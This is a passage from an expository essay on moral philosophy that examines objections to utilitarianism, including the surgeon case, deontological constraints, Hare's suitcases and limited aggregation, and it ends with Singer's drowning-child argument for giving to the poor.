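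The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey published the other case in 1957. A crime has stirred up racial hatred in a town, and the sheriff knows that a riot will kill several people unless he punishes somebody soon. He can't find the culprit, but he can frame an innocent man, whose execution would prevent the riot. In both cases total welfare seems to be higher if the innocent man dies, so act utilitarianism seems to imply that killing him is right.

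### What the cases test

The surgeon's case mainly tests consequentialism, the claim that only outcomes matter, rather than the adding up of welfare. If she had only enough of a drug to save either five patients or one, nearly everyone would want her to save the five. Dropping the requirement to maximize wouldn't help much, since she would no longer have to kill the man but would still be allowed to.

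The sheriff's case tests welfarism too. To a utilitarian, the injustice of punishing an innocent man matters only through its effects on people's welfare. Someone who thinks unjust punishment is bad in itself can condemn the sheriff and remain a consequentialist. But if the rioters would lynch several innocent people, framing one man would also reduce the number of people who suffer injustice, so the case tests consequentialism again.

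A consequentialist could similarly say that, in the surgeon case, one killing makes an outcome worse than five deaths from disease do. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) argues that this gives up what made consequentialism compelling. On his account, its appeal comes from a view of action on which only outcomes matter, so killing and letting die are treated alike. Ranking killings as worse outcomes reintroduces the distinction between them.

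The main alternative is to accept moral constraints, which forbid certain kinds of acts even when they would produce a better outcome. Philosophers who accept them are called deontologists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* lists the ban on killing innocent people among the strengths of their approach.

The ban can't cover every act that causes one death and prevents five. As Frances Kamm (2024) recounts, Philippa Foot noticed that even many non-consequentialists would let the driver of a runaway tram steer it away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. Foot's explanation was that the driver will kill somebody either way, whereas the surgeon can let her patients die. But most people would also let a bystander turn the tram, even though a bystander who does nothing kills nobody. Many deontologists therefore argue instead that the surgeon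 uses the healthy man's body to save the others, while turning the tram would save the five even if the side track were empty.

### The risk of being found out

Utilitarians often reply that killing the patient would not do the most good. The surgeon saves five people and kills one, for a net gain of four lives. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone finds out, and that the discovery would lead to 1,000 deaths because frightened people would stay away from hospitals. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so the killing has an expected value of 4 − 10 = −6 lives.

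On these figures, the surgeon's killing would do more good than harm only if the chance of exposure were below 0.4%. If each transplant has only an 80% chance of working, the expected gain falls to 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3 lives and the limit to 0.3%. Few people planning a murder could reasonably be that confident of avoiding exposure. The sheriff takes similar risks, since a deputy may talk or the real criminal may strike again. Richard Hare concluded that people should train themselves not even to consider such acts.

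This reply gives utilitarians good grounds to condemn almost any such killing in real life. But a critic can change the case to remove the risks. Suppose the healthy man has no family, the surgeon can make his death look like a stroke, and she will die that night without telling anyone. The chance of exposure is now zero and the expected value is +4. Act utilitarians make a claim about what makes *any* act right, so their view must cover this case even if it is far-fetched. The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart accepted that the sheriff might have to frame the innocent man, though he admitted he was unhappy about it.

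Bernard Williams, who debated Smart in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), complained that utilitarians tend to bring in remote effects when they need them to reach a comfortable answer. The figures above support his complaint. If the chance of exposure is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected value is 4 − 1 = +3, and the killing is right by utilitarian standards. Nobody has measured either probability. A utilitarian who is certain that the killing is wrong before seeing any numbers must be basing that certainty on something other than the calculation.

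The calculation also seems to give the wrong reason for condemning the surgeon. It counts the healthy man's death as one life lost and the public's fear of hospitals as ten. Most people think the killing is wrong mainly because of what she does to him, and would think so even if nobody found out.

A utilitarian can still accept the verdict in the secret case and argue that our reaction to such a strange story is unreliable. Utilitarians also have arguments against constraints, and these don't depend on how we react to the surgeon.

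### Killing one person to prevent five killings

Suppose that five murderers are each about to kill a different innocent person, and you can stop them all only by killing a sixth innocent person. Deontologists usually say that you must not. Samuel Scheffler pointed out that this is puzzling. At least one innocent person will be killed whatever you do, so if killing is so terrible, why is it wrong to make sure that there is less of it? Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Bruns (2021) distinguishes several versions of it, about what we should be concerned with, aim at, prefer and value.

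One answer is that the reason not to kill is agent-relative, meaning that it gives each person a different aim. Your aim is that *you* don't kill, and each would-be murderer should likewise aim not to kill. Critics say that this makes morality a matter of preserving one's own innocence. The answer also needs refining. Suppose that you poisoned five people yesterday and can get the antidote only by killing someone today. If your aim were to kill as few people as possible over your life, you would have to kill today. Most deontologists think you shouldn't, so the aim would have to be that you don't kill *now*, which is harder to explain.

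Robert Nozick's answer avoids this problem because it doesn't treat constraints as aims. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he described them as "side constraints", which limit what we may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing murder. He based them on the fact that people live separate lives. When a surgeon kills one patient to save five others, the patient loses everything and other people benefit, and there is no larger being that loses a little and gains more.

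This is part of the more general idea that we should respect some values and not only promote them. T. M. Scanlon gave the example of friendship. Someone who betrays a friend to make several new ones doesn't show how much he values friendship. Deontologists think that someone who kills one person to save five makes a similar mistake about the value of human life.

Utilitarians object that we don't reason like this about our own good. If pain is bad for you, it would be silly to refuse one painful operation now if that meant undergoing five equally painful ones later. Nozick has a good reply, which is that the person who has the operation also gets the benefit, while the surgeon's victim does not. Deontologists still have to explain an unusual kind of reason, but this doesn't seem to me to be a paradox, because their view contains no contradiction.

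In *Morality, Mortality* (1996), Kamm tried to explain why it is wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings by appealing to inviolability. If such killing were permissible, others would be allowed to kill anyone for that purpose, including the five. If it is not permissible, everyone has a higher status, which she calls inviolability. A murderer violates this status but doesn't remove it, because nobody was allowed to kill his victim. Killing one person to save the rest therefore could not make people more inviolable.

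Shelly Kagan replied that we might also want the status of someone whom others must save, even if this means killing someone else. A ban on killing makes us more inviolable but weakens our claim to be rescued. Kamm's account answers the charge about clean hands by showing how a constraint could express concern for all six people. But it doesn't by itself show that inviolability is more important than rescue, and even if a status would be good to have, it doesn't follow that we have it.

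### How many lives are enough

Suppose killing one innocent person were the only way to prevent the annihilation of all sentient life in the universe. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, thinks it implausible that the killing would still be wrong. Nozick left open whether his constraints held in a catastrophe. Many deontologists accept a threshold, a number of lives above which a constraint no longer holds.

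The threshold is hard to locate. If it is 1,000 lives, the surgeon may not kill one person to save 999 but may do so to save 1,000, though the last person's life is worth no more than anyone else's. Deontologists can answer that the threshold is vague. There is no exact speed at which driving past a school becomes reckless, but driving past one at 150 miles an hour certainly is. Vagueness would explain why there is no exact number, but deontologists should still be able to say something about why it takes roughly a thousand lives to outweigh the constraint and not roughly two.

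Absolutists, who accept no threshold, have a similar problem with risk. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, so if it is always wrong to risk punishing an innocent person, we must never punish anyone. Suppose instead that we may punish someone as long as the chance of innocence is at most 5%. A judge with two defendants, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, may then jail either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so jailing both seems to be forbidden if we treat it as a single act. Absolutists therefore need a cutoff too, and what theirs permits depends on whether we count jailing both defendants as one act or two.

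### Killing and letting die

Constraints also require a line between doing harm and allowing it, since otherwise the surgeon would violate the ban on killing five times by leaving her patients to die. Jonathan Bennett argued that no general way of drawing this line gives it the moral importance that deontologists need. Staying still can count as doing something, and Foot herself noted that an actor who fails to turn up usually spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. The same movement can also fall on either side of the line. A doctor who unplugs a dying patient's life support lets him die, but a gangster who sneaks in and unplugs an informant kills him.

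The life-support example is less damaging than it looks. The doctor withdraws help that the hospital itself provides, while the gangster interferes with help that someone else provides. It makes sense to treat these differently, just as we distinguish a man who stops giving to a charity from one who robs it. The distinction can be real even though hard cases show that it is complicated.

The deeper complaint is that the victim is equally dead whether killed or allowed to die. In *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*, Henning (2025) accepts much of this but still defends the ban. He argues that changing course is harder to justify than staying on track. On his view, we may not kill one person to save another because killing is no better than letting die, rather than because it is worse. This works well when there is one life on each side. When killing one person would save five, killing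 does have something in its favor, so inertia would have to outweigh a net gain of four lives. A utilitarian will also suspect that inertia of that strength just favors whoever is already safe.

### What a bystander should hope for

Suppose Jack can prevent five murders by killing one innocent person, and you are watching but can do nothing. Jack's victim matters no more to you than any of the other five, so it seems you should hope that Jack kills the one. But if there is a moral constraint against killing, then you should hope that Jack does something wrong. Utilitarians conclude that the constraint isn't very important, because what is important is what we should care about, and here you should care more about the five lives.

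Deontologists who believe in agent-relative reasons can accept the hope. A chess player may hope that her opponent overlooks a winning move while knowing that he has every reason to play it. The comparison is limited, because the players are rivals and we usually expect morality to give Jack and a well-meaning onlooker the same concerns.

Kieran Setiya denies that you should hope Jack kills. He holds that if it is wrong to harm one person to benefit others, we shouldn't want other people to do it either. In *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), Richard Yetter Chappell found this convincing as an account of common sense. Cox and Hammerton disagreed in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (2021), arguing that Setiya's account misses some features of constraints.

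Chappell later used Setiya's view to build a new version of the paradox. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), a man called Protagonist can stop five murderers by killing a sixth person, and there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Murders |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person and stops the murderers | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person but fails to stop the murderers | 6 |
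| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun | 6 |

Chappell calls one outcome "vastly" preferable to another if the gap between them is bigger than the difference that one more ordinary murder makes. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If constraints matter, we should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
2. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention, in which Protagonist does the same wrong and five more people die.
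3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings, since the same people die and Protagonist at least meant well.
4. So Five Killings must be vastly preferable to Six Killings.
5. But Six Killings contains only one more ordinary murder than Five Killings, so it is not vastly worse.

If each ordinary murder lowers an outcome's score by one, an illustrative assumption that Chappell doesn't make, Five Killings scores −5 and Six Killings scores −6. One Killing to Prevent Five has to score below −5, and Failed Prevention can't score below −6. The difference between saving five people and failing to save them must then be less than one point. NTU's abstract for Chappell's talk *Preference and Prevention* (2022) concludes that constraints are incompatible with taking their violations seriously.

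Setiya defended the preference in step 1 by saying that once only a wrongful killing can save the five, "the damage has been done". Chappell replies that this gives far too little weight to whether the five actually live. That seems right, because once Protagonist has killed his victim, we should hope desperately that the killing saves the five.

The argument has less force against a deontologist who relies on agent-relative reasons. She can reject step 1 for bystanders and let them hope that Protagonist kills. She can also reject step 5 for Protagonist, because the extra murder in Six Killings is his own and he has a special reason not to commit it. But then she still faces the original hope argument. When a reader of *The Cost of Constraints* took roughly this position, Chappell asked why Protagonist should care about avoiding "wrongness" if everyone ought to want him to act wrongly.

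The question is uncomfortable, but a deontologist can answer that Protagonist has a duty to the person in front of him that onlookers do not have. Chappell (2026) concludes in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* that either consequentialism is correct, or morality is lamentable and kind people should coordinate against it. Someone who accepts the second option still believes in constraints.

### Six people in suitcases

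Caspar Hare's argument starts from what is good for each person. Six people are inside suitcases, five on a railway track in front of a runaway train and the sixth on a footbridge above. Toppling the sixth suitcase onto the track will stop the train but kill the person inside. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Toppling the suitcase raises each person's chance of survival from 1/6 to 5/6.

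Toppling is better by ex ante Pareto, the premise about people's prospects in Harsanyi's theorem. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that you should do it. He reasons that when you are dealing with one person, it is fine to do what has the best expected outcome for that person, and that dealing with a group can be made up of many such dealings. The case is especially awkward for Nozick, who objected that the person we sacrifice gets nothing in return, because here all six people get a much better chance of living.

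A deontologist might say that you should topple the suitcase if nobody knows who is in it, but not if you do know. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) shows that this compromise can lead to a bad outcome when toppling the suitcase takes time. In this version there are three people, two on the track and one on the bridge, so toppling raises each person's chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3. To topple the suitcase, you must push a rusty lever from noon until the trolley arrives at 1:15, and everyone will look out of their suitcases by 1:00. At noon, pushing is in everyone's interest, so you start. At 1:00 you see that Ana is on the bridge. Pushing is no longer in her interest, so you stop. The other two die anyway, and Ana is left shaken by how close she came to death. Walking away at noon would have been better for her and no worse for anyone else.

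You could avoid this by predicting at noon that you will stop. But suppose the lever works instantly and you can pull it either at noon or at 1:00. Pulling it at noon, but not at 1:00, will leave the two survivors mildly traumatized. You know you won't pull it once you can see who is on the bridge, so you pull it at noon, upsetting two people just to avoid learning something relevant.

Judith Jarvis Thomson once held a view that escapes both problems. She thought you may go through with the killing after you learn who will die, as long as the killing was in everyone's interest beforehand. Kowalczyk objects that this makes too much depend on the past. On her view, if you had foreseen the situation thirty years ago, it would matter today whether you had also foreseen who would be on the bridge.

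Kowalczyk answers the remaining deontologist, who would never topple the suitcase, by imagining a second track with its own runaway trolley and three suitcases full of sand. You have a button for each person. Ana's button moves her to the matching place on the second track, where the suitcase on the bridge will fall and stop the trolley. This raises her chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3 and affects nobody else, so it seems you should press it. The same is then true of Ben's button and Cleo's. But pressing all three has the same result as toppling the suitcase in the original case. So the deontologist's ranking is circular: she ranks one button above none, two above one, three above two, and none above three. To avoid this, she would have to refuse somebody a better chance of survival when no one else is affected, and she couldn't say she was refusing for that person's sake.

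### Whether better prospects are enough

Deontologists can still question whether ex ante Pareto applies to killing, since an act can be in your interest without your having agreed to it. Setiya (2020), in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, argues that not knowing who will die affects the ethics of killing, but he concludes only that you *may* topple the suitcase, not that you must. He thinks people's interest in surviving has to be weighed against their right to be free of interference, and he sees no exact way to do this. Kowalczyk replies that the case seems no different if the suitcases contain children too young to have much autonomy. He also suggests counting a loss of autonomy as a harm. If a blood transfusion would save a Jehovah's Witness but seriously violate her autonomy, it may not be better for her, in which case ex ante Pareto doesn't require us to give it.

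Another difficulty is that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to them. In Hare's case, Ana has a 5/6 chance of surviving if you topple the suitcase. But "the person on the bridge" is certain to die if you do, and that person might be Ana. *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is therefore not well defined as it stands. Kowalczyk thinks we can avoid this problem by using objective probabilities, for instance if a random device has yet to shuffle the suitcases. That works for some versions of the case, but in the original the suitcases are already in place, and a deontologist can say that she owes her justification to whoever is actually on the bridge. The five people on the track could ask for a justification too.

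Even if you should topple the suitcase, it doesn't follow that the surgeon may kill her patient. The patient knows that he is healthy, and killing him was never in his interest. To extend the conclusion to the surgeon, a utilitarian needs Kowalczyk's further arguments about choices over time, each of which relies on principles that a deontologist could reject. The debate continues, and a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, notes that deontologists themselves disagree about whether to push.

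The suitcase case is a stronger objection to constraints than the older paradox because it relies on the deontologist's own concern for separate individuals. She can stay consistent by refusing to topple the suitcase and letting bystanders hope for acts she thinks are wrong. The utilitarian can be consistent too, but only by accepting that the surgeon should kill when she is certain to get away with it. Someone who finds both positions unacceptable could give up constraints and keep prerogatives, which are permissions to do less than the best. On that view the surgeon may kill her patient but doesn't have to, so the healthy man still lacks the protection most people think he has.

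## Adding up benefits and harms across different people

Utilitarians let gains to some people make up for losses to others. Suppose a government spends its whole health budget on curing a common, mild illness and leaves a few people to suffer from a rare and terrible one. The government has broken no ban on harming the innocent, but many people would still say it treated those few unjustly, however large the total benefit.

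In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls objected that people arrive at utilitarianism by extending one person's prudence to a whole society, which treats many people as if they were one. "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons," he wrote. Nozick similarly objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that no "social entity" bears a society's losses and enjoys its gains. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (McKerlie 1988) quotes a 1970 passage in which Thomas Nagel writes of the "extremely strict position" that one person's gain can never compensate for another's sacrifice.

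If the separateness of persons objection is a complaint about how utilitarians reason, it applies to Sidgwick, who argued from prudence, but not to Harsanyi's theorem. Chappell and Meissner (2023) note in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that such a complaint would undermine only one argument for utilitarianism. Most critics object to what utilitarians conclude, for different reasons. Some deny that a gain to one person can ever make up for a loss to another. Others think that utilitarians care too little about the worse off, or are wrong to let enough trivial benefits outweigh a grave harm.

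### Repaying one person's loss with another's gain

If a gain to one person could never justify a loss to another, we could not tax a rich man to pay for a poor child's medicine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use such taxes to answer the objection that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Chappell and Meissner add, following David Brink, that Rawls's own principles often require sacrifices from the wealthy without repaying them. Nozick would have accepted that we may not tax the rich man for this purpose. As McKerlie observes, Rawls thought the separateness of persons supported equality, while Nozick thought it supported individual rights. They probably relied on more than the fact that people live separate lives, which utilitarians don't deny.

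Nagel himself later criticized Nozick's use of the idea. In an essay reprinted in *Reading Nozick* (1981), he wrote that we can make sense of compensation between people without "the silly idea of a social entity". He argued that we need only believe, as most people do, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one to receive it.

A related worry is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Suppose Connie has only enough antivenom to save one of two poison victims, and she feels no more torn than if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that she is making a moral mistake, but he thinks a utilitarian can avoid it by valuing each victim's welfare as a separate good. The two goods have equal weight, so Connie should feel pulled both ways and regret the death of the victim she doesn't save. This is a good answer about how Connie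 should feel, but it doesn't address the other complaints, which are about whom we should help.

### More weight for the worse off

Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. They still add across people, but they first convert each person's welfare w into a score g(w) that rises more and more slowly as w increases. Parfit called this the priority view. Suppose that g(w) is the square root of w, and that we can help only one of two people.

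| Who benefits | Gain in welfare | Gain in weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at 4, who rises to 14 | 10 | √14 − √4 = 1.74 |
| Someone at 100, who rises to 120 | 20 | √120 − √100 = 0.95 |

A utilitarian helps the person at 100, and a prioritarian helps the person at 4. The prioritarian gives the worse-off person only limited priority, and would help the better-off person if that person's gain were 38 instead of 20.

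Prioritarians don't object to inequality as such. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, compares the badly off to mountaineers who find it hard to breathe because of how high they are, not because other people are lower down. Prioritarians therefore avoid an objection that egalitarians face. If some people see well and others are partly blind, anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that it would be in one way better if everybody became completely blind.

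It is harder to say how much priority the worse off should get. Nagel imagined a parent choosing between a city, where a child with a painful disability could get special treatment, and a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) set the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Nagel thought the disabled child's needs were more urgent, but the suburb still scores higher under the square-root rule, by 8 to 7.63. The city scores slightly higher under a much steeper rule, g(w) = −1/w.

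Utilitarians often reply that they already favor the poor in practice, because money benefits poor people more. Venkatesh's *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* also considers relative poverty and hierarchy, and argues that the theory is egalitarian enough. This is a fair answer about income, but it doesn't address the case of Nagel's second child, who gains less from moving than the healthy child does.

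Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a serious objection to the priority view in 2009. A young woman will soon have either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal chances, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. One treatment would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, so that she could sit up by herself all day but would still need help to move about. The other would cure the slight impairment. In surveys, people tend to be indifferent between the two, which suggests that the treatments are about equally good for her and that a stranger choosing for her could reasonably pick either. But if one person will certainly have the very severe impairment and another the slight one, it seems we should help the first. Prioritarians cannot explain this difference, because they give a low level of welfare the same extra weight whether it is the life of one of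 two people or one of two possible outcomes for the same person.

Parfit replied with a set of cases. In each, we can either raise someone from 10 to 20 or raise someone from 80 to 91.

- **Known positions:** Tom is at 10 and Ted is at 80.
- **Unknown positions:** One of them is at 10 and the other is at 80, but we don't know which.
- **Tom alone:** Our choice affects only Tom, who is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80.

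Otsuka and Voorhoeve would help the worse-off person when the choice affects two people. When it affects only Tom, they think it reasonable to choose the larger expected benefit, at least if we ignore how he compares with everyone else. Parfit objected that Tom's possible gains and their chances are the same in the last two cases, so it is hard to see why we should treat him differently. Parfit also thought it makes no difference whether we know who is worse off. On his view, we should help whoever is at 10 in every case.

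A utilitarian can run this argument in reverse. If we should choose the larger expected benefit when only Tom is involved, and the three cases must have the same answer, then we should also give the larger benefit to Ted when we know that he is the one who is well off. Parfit avoids that conclusion, but he has to choose what is worse for Tom in expectation, even though nobody else stands to gain. Many people would rather accept this than help Ted, but it is an odd way to show concern for Tom.

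### Jones and the football match

In T. M. Scanlon's best-known case, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. We can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that many people are enjoying. It seems we should help Jones however many people are watching. Scanlon's explanation is that we must be able to justify our actions to each person separately. No single viewer's objection to missing some football is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to the pain, and the viewers can't combine theirs.

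Parfit suggested that we should help Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers. But giving priority to the worse off only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh his pain. Suppose rescuing Jones raises his well-being from 4 to 14, and each viewer is at 100 and gains 0.01 from the match. On a plain sum, 1,000 viewers balance Jones's pain. With the square-root weighting, it takes about 3,500. Anyone who thinks no audience could be large enough has to object to adding up benefits across people.

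One defense of adding is that we are bad at imagining large numbers. People react much the same to a million viewers as to a billion, so Chappell and Meissner think we shouldn't trust the feeling that no number of viewers is enough. This gives some reason for caution. But Scanlon doesn't claim that the viewers' total enjoyment is small, and someone who understands how large it is might still side with Jones.

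Health services face the same problem. In 1990 a state commission in Oregon proposed ranking treatments for poor patients by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, a measure that counts a year in full health as one. Voorhoeve recounts that capping teeth ranked above treating terminal appendicitis.

### Saving one person or five

If people's claims compete only one against one, it isn't obvious why we should save five people instead of one. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued that we needn't. He imagined six people who will die without a drug. There is enough to save either David, who needs all of it, or the five others, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone a 50% chance of survival. He thought that each of the five stands to lose only his own life, as David does, and that nobody suffers the combined loss.

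A standard reply, which Iwao Hirose has defended, doesn't add anything up:

1. Saving only David is exactly as good as saving only Ana, who is one of the five, because it shouldn't matter who the survivor is.
2. Saving Ana and the other four is better than saving only Ana, because it is better for four people and worse for nobody.
3. So saving the five is better than saving David.

Taurek would have to reject the first step. He could say that neither rescue is better but that they are not *exactly* equal, much as a career in law may be neither better nor worse than one in music. A slightly higher salary in law might then not make it the better career. But four more lives are not a slight improvement, and if Ben joins Ana and we still toss the coin as before, he can fairly complain that his life has made no difference. The argument gives good grounds for saving the greater number, but it works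 only because everyone stands to lose the same thing, and it doesn't show how to weigh a life against headaches.

### From one death to many headaches

Alastair Norcross accepts that enough headaches can outweigh a life. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he points out that lowering the speed limit would save lives, but most of us don't think we have to do it, because slower journeys would inconvenience so many people. So we already seem to trade lives for small conveniences.

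Critics can answer that each driver accepts a small risk for his own convenience. Suppose a billion people each take a pill that cures their headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them. On average, one person will die. Everyone may still have made a sensible choice, since people take larger risks whenever they drive to a pharmacy. Jones, by contrast, gets nothing in return for being left in pain. But this puts the critic in the same position as someone who would topple a suitcase only before learning who is inside. She would let everyone take the pill, but if she knew who was going to die, she would save that person and leave the rest with their headaches.

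Norcross also uses what philosophers call a spectrum argument, which doesn't involve risk. One version runs like this:

1. It is bad if one person dies young, but it would be worse if ten people lost the use of their arms and legs for life.
2. It would be worse again if a hundred people lost the use of their legs.
3. We can continue in this way through lost feet, broken bones and weeks of migraine. Each harm is a little milder than the last, but ten times as many people suffer it.
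4. After, say, twelve steps, a trillion people have a mild headache.
5. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.
6. So a trillion mild headaches are worse than one early death.

Anyone who thinks a step is too steep can add more people or insert harms of intermediate severity. To reject the conclusion while keeping step 5, a critic must hold that the series contains a harm that no number of slightly milder harms can outweigh. She can say that the boundary is vague, which would explain why we can't find it. But a tiny difference in how bad the harm is for each person would still have to matter more there than any difference in numbers. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue instead that "worse than" may not be transitive, which would make step 5 false. We could then keep our judgments about every pair, but every outcome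 in a set might be worse than some other, leaving no best choice. Philosophers use similar arguments about trading quality of life for numbers of people.

### Counting only comparable claims

Many people would save five lives rather than one, and would also save one life rather than cure any number of headaches. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2022) found that judgments of this kind are common among people who aren't philosophers. In 2014, Voorhoeve developed a theory to fit these judgments, building on Kamm's idea that some benefits are irrelevant when much more is at stake for someone else. On this theory, known as limited aggregation, we add up people's claims to our help, but only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

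Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from losing a leg 20, and a claim to be saved from breaking a finger 3. A claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Choice | Claims that count | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 6 legs | 100 against 120 | The six who would lose a leg |
| 6 legs or 50 fingers | 120 against 150 | The fifty who would break a finger |
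| 1 death or 50 fingers | 100 against 0 | The person who would die |

These answers form a cycle. If all three groups need help and we can help only one, the broken fingers don't count, because somebody's life is at stake, and we should save the six people's legs. But if it becomes impossible to save the dying person, the fingers count again, and we should help the fifty people instead of the six. It is strange that losing this option should change our choice, since we weren't going to save the dying person anyway. Voorhoeve accepts this kind of change, arguing that which claims are relevant depends on what else is at stake.

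Patrick Tomlin pointed out a more troubling inconsistency in 2017. On this view, if we can save either six people from each losing a leg or fifty people from each losing a finger, we should help the fifty. But if we add one dying person to each group, the fingers no longer count, because they are now weighed against a death, while the legs still do. We should therefore switch to helping the group with the six, even though we added the same claim to both sides and will save one life either way.

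Chappell and Meissner describe an argument from Parfit about repeated choices. Suppose we would rather give one person another year of life than give any number of other people another minute each. If we make this choice once for each person in a community of 1,051,201 people, everybody gains a year. If we had given the extra minute to all the others every time, everyone would have gained 1,051,200 minutes, which is two years.

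A defender of limited aggregation can say that we should judge the whole series together, since each person stands to gain far more than a minute from it. Chappell and Meissner reply that giving everyone a minute is worth the same each time, whatever we do on other occasions, so if it is better to give the minutes throughout the series, it must be better to do so once. A critic could deny that the value of each choice is independent of the others. But then whether we should give Ana her year today depends on how many similar choices we will make later, and we may have no idea how many there will be. These problems make limited aggregation much less attractive than the ordinary judgments it is meant to capture, though they don't prove it false.

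### Pleasures that seem not to deserve their weight

Someone who accepts adding up welfare might still object to some of what utilitarians include. Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If a monster gets 100 units of welfare from each apple and everyone else gets one unit, a utilitarian must give it all the apples. Giving priority to the worse off helps less than one might expect. If a monster and an ordinary person both start with zero welfare and gain it in proportion to what they eat, the square-root rule divides 101 apples by giving the monster 100 and the person one.

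Parfit thought the case misleading because we can't really imagine a life millions of times better than a very good human life. We may instead picture a greedy man and resent him. That makes our reaction to the case less reliable, but the utilitarian still has to accept the conclusion if such a being is possible. Other theories have similar problems. If we put the worst-off person first, someone who remains miserable and gains only slightly from enormous resources could take nearly everything.

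Williams described a more realistic case, in which a small racial minority does no harm but the other citizens are so prejudiced that they find even the knowledge of its presence very disagreeable. Attempts to change their minds would be slow and would probably fail. Suppose that expelling the minority would reduce the welfare of each of its 1,000 members by 50 units and raise that of each of a million other citizens by 0.1. The total gain of 100,000 units exceeds the total loss of 50,000, so a utilitarian calculation favors expulsion.

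Limited aggregation would block this version because the majority's claims are so weak. It wouldn't help if the prejudice were strong enough to make each citizen seriously unhappy, and many people would think the distress should count for nothing even then. Harsanyi agreed and proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill toward other people, and that goodwill toward one person can't require us to help him hurt another.

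Ignoring a bigot's distress and malicious pleasure gives the answer most people want, but it creates two problems for a utilitarian. A bigot's distress is as real as anyone else's, so a hedonist who leaves it out no longer counts all welfare. Ignoring these feelings also conflicts with ex ante Pareto, which Harsanyi needed for his theorem. Suppose that a false rumor about the minority's suffering would please a bigot and affect nobody else. Spreading it would be better for him and worse for no one, so ex ante Pareto implies that it would be an improvement, but it isn't one if we ignore his malicious pleasure.

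Williams considered a different exclusion, under which utilitarians would ignore distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. That would exclude the prejudiced majority's distress, but also the guilt of a decent person who has done something terrible because the utilitarian calculation required it. A utilitarian could instead count the majority's distress in full and argue that giving in to prejudice nearly always makes things worse in the long run. That is probably true, but the minority's safety would then depend on whether the long-run harm outweighs the majority's distress. Rawls proposed settling first what justice requires and giving no weight to any satisfaction that depends on violating it. His view protects the minority however great the majority's distress, but someone who accepts it can no longer use total welfare to decide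 what is just.

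## How much sacrifice utilitarianism demands

Affluent people can usually do more good by giving their spare money to the very poor than by spending it on themselves. Act utilitarians hold that people should give their own welfare no extra weight, so their view implies that most affluent people act wrongly nearly every day. Tanyi (2015), in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, divides the usual objection to such demands into two claims: that consequentialism requires extreme sacrifices, and that an adequate morality can't require them. Utilitarians have disputed both claims.

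### Singer's pond

The best-known argument for large sacrifices comes from Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. When he wrote it, poverty, a cyclone and civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid and had already sunk more than £275 million into developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Singer argued roughly as follows:

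1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to relief organizations, affluent people can prevent such suffering and death without a comparable sacrifice.
4. So they ought to give, and to keep giving until they would be sacrificing something comparable.

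Singer supported the second premise with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. If you walk past, you ought to wade in and save the child, even though you will get your clothes muddy. Your obligation would be the same if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing. He also thought distance was irrelevant, because relief organizations had expert staff in places like Bengal who could direct a donation nearly as well as the donor could help a neighbor.

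A weaker principle would require us to prevent very bad things only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer preferred the stronger one, which he thought would leave donors nearly as poor as a Bengali refugee. But even under the weaker principle, he argued, people ought to give away the money they spend on new clothes they don't need for warmth. He considered such giving a duty, though most people call it charity and see nothing wrong with not doing it.

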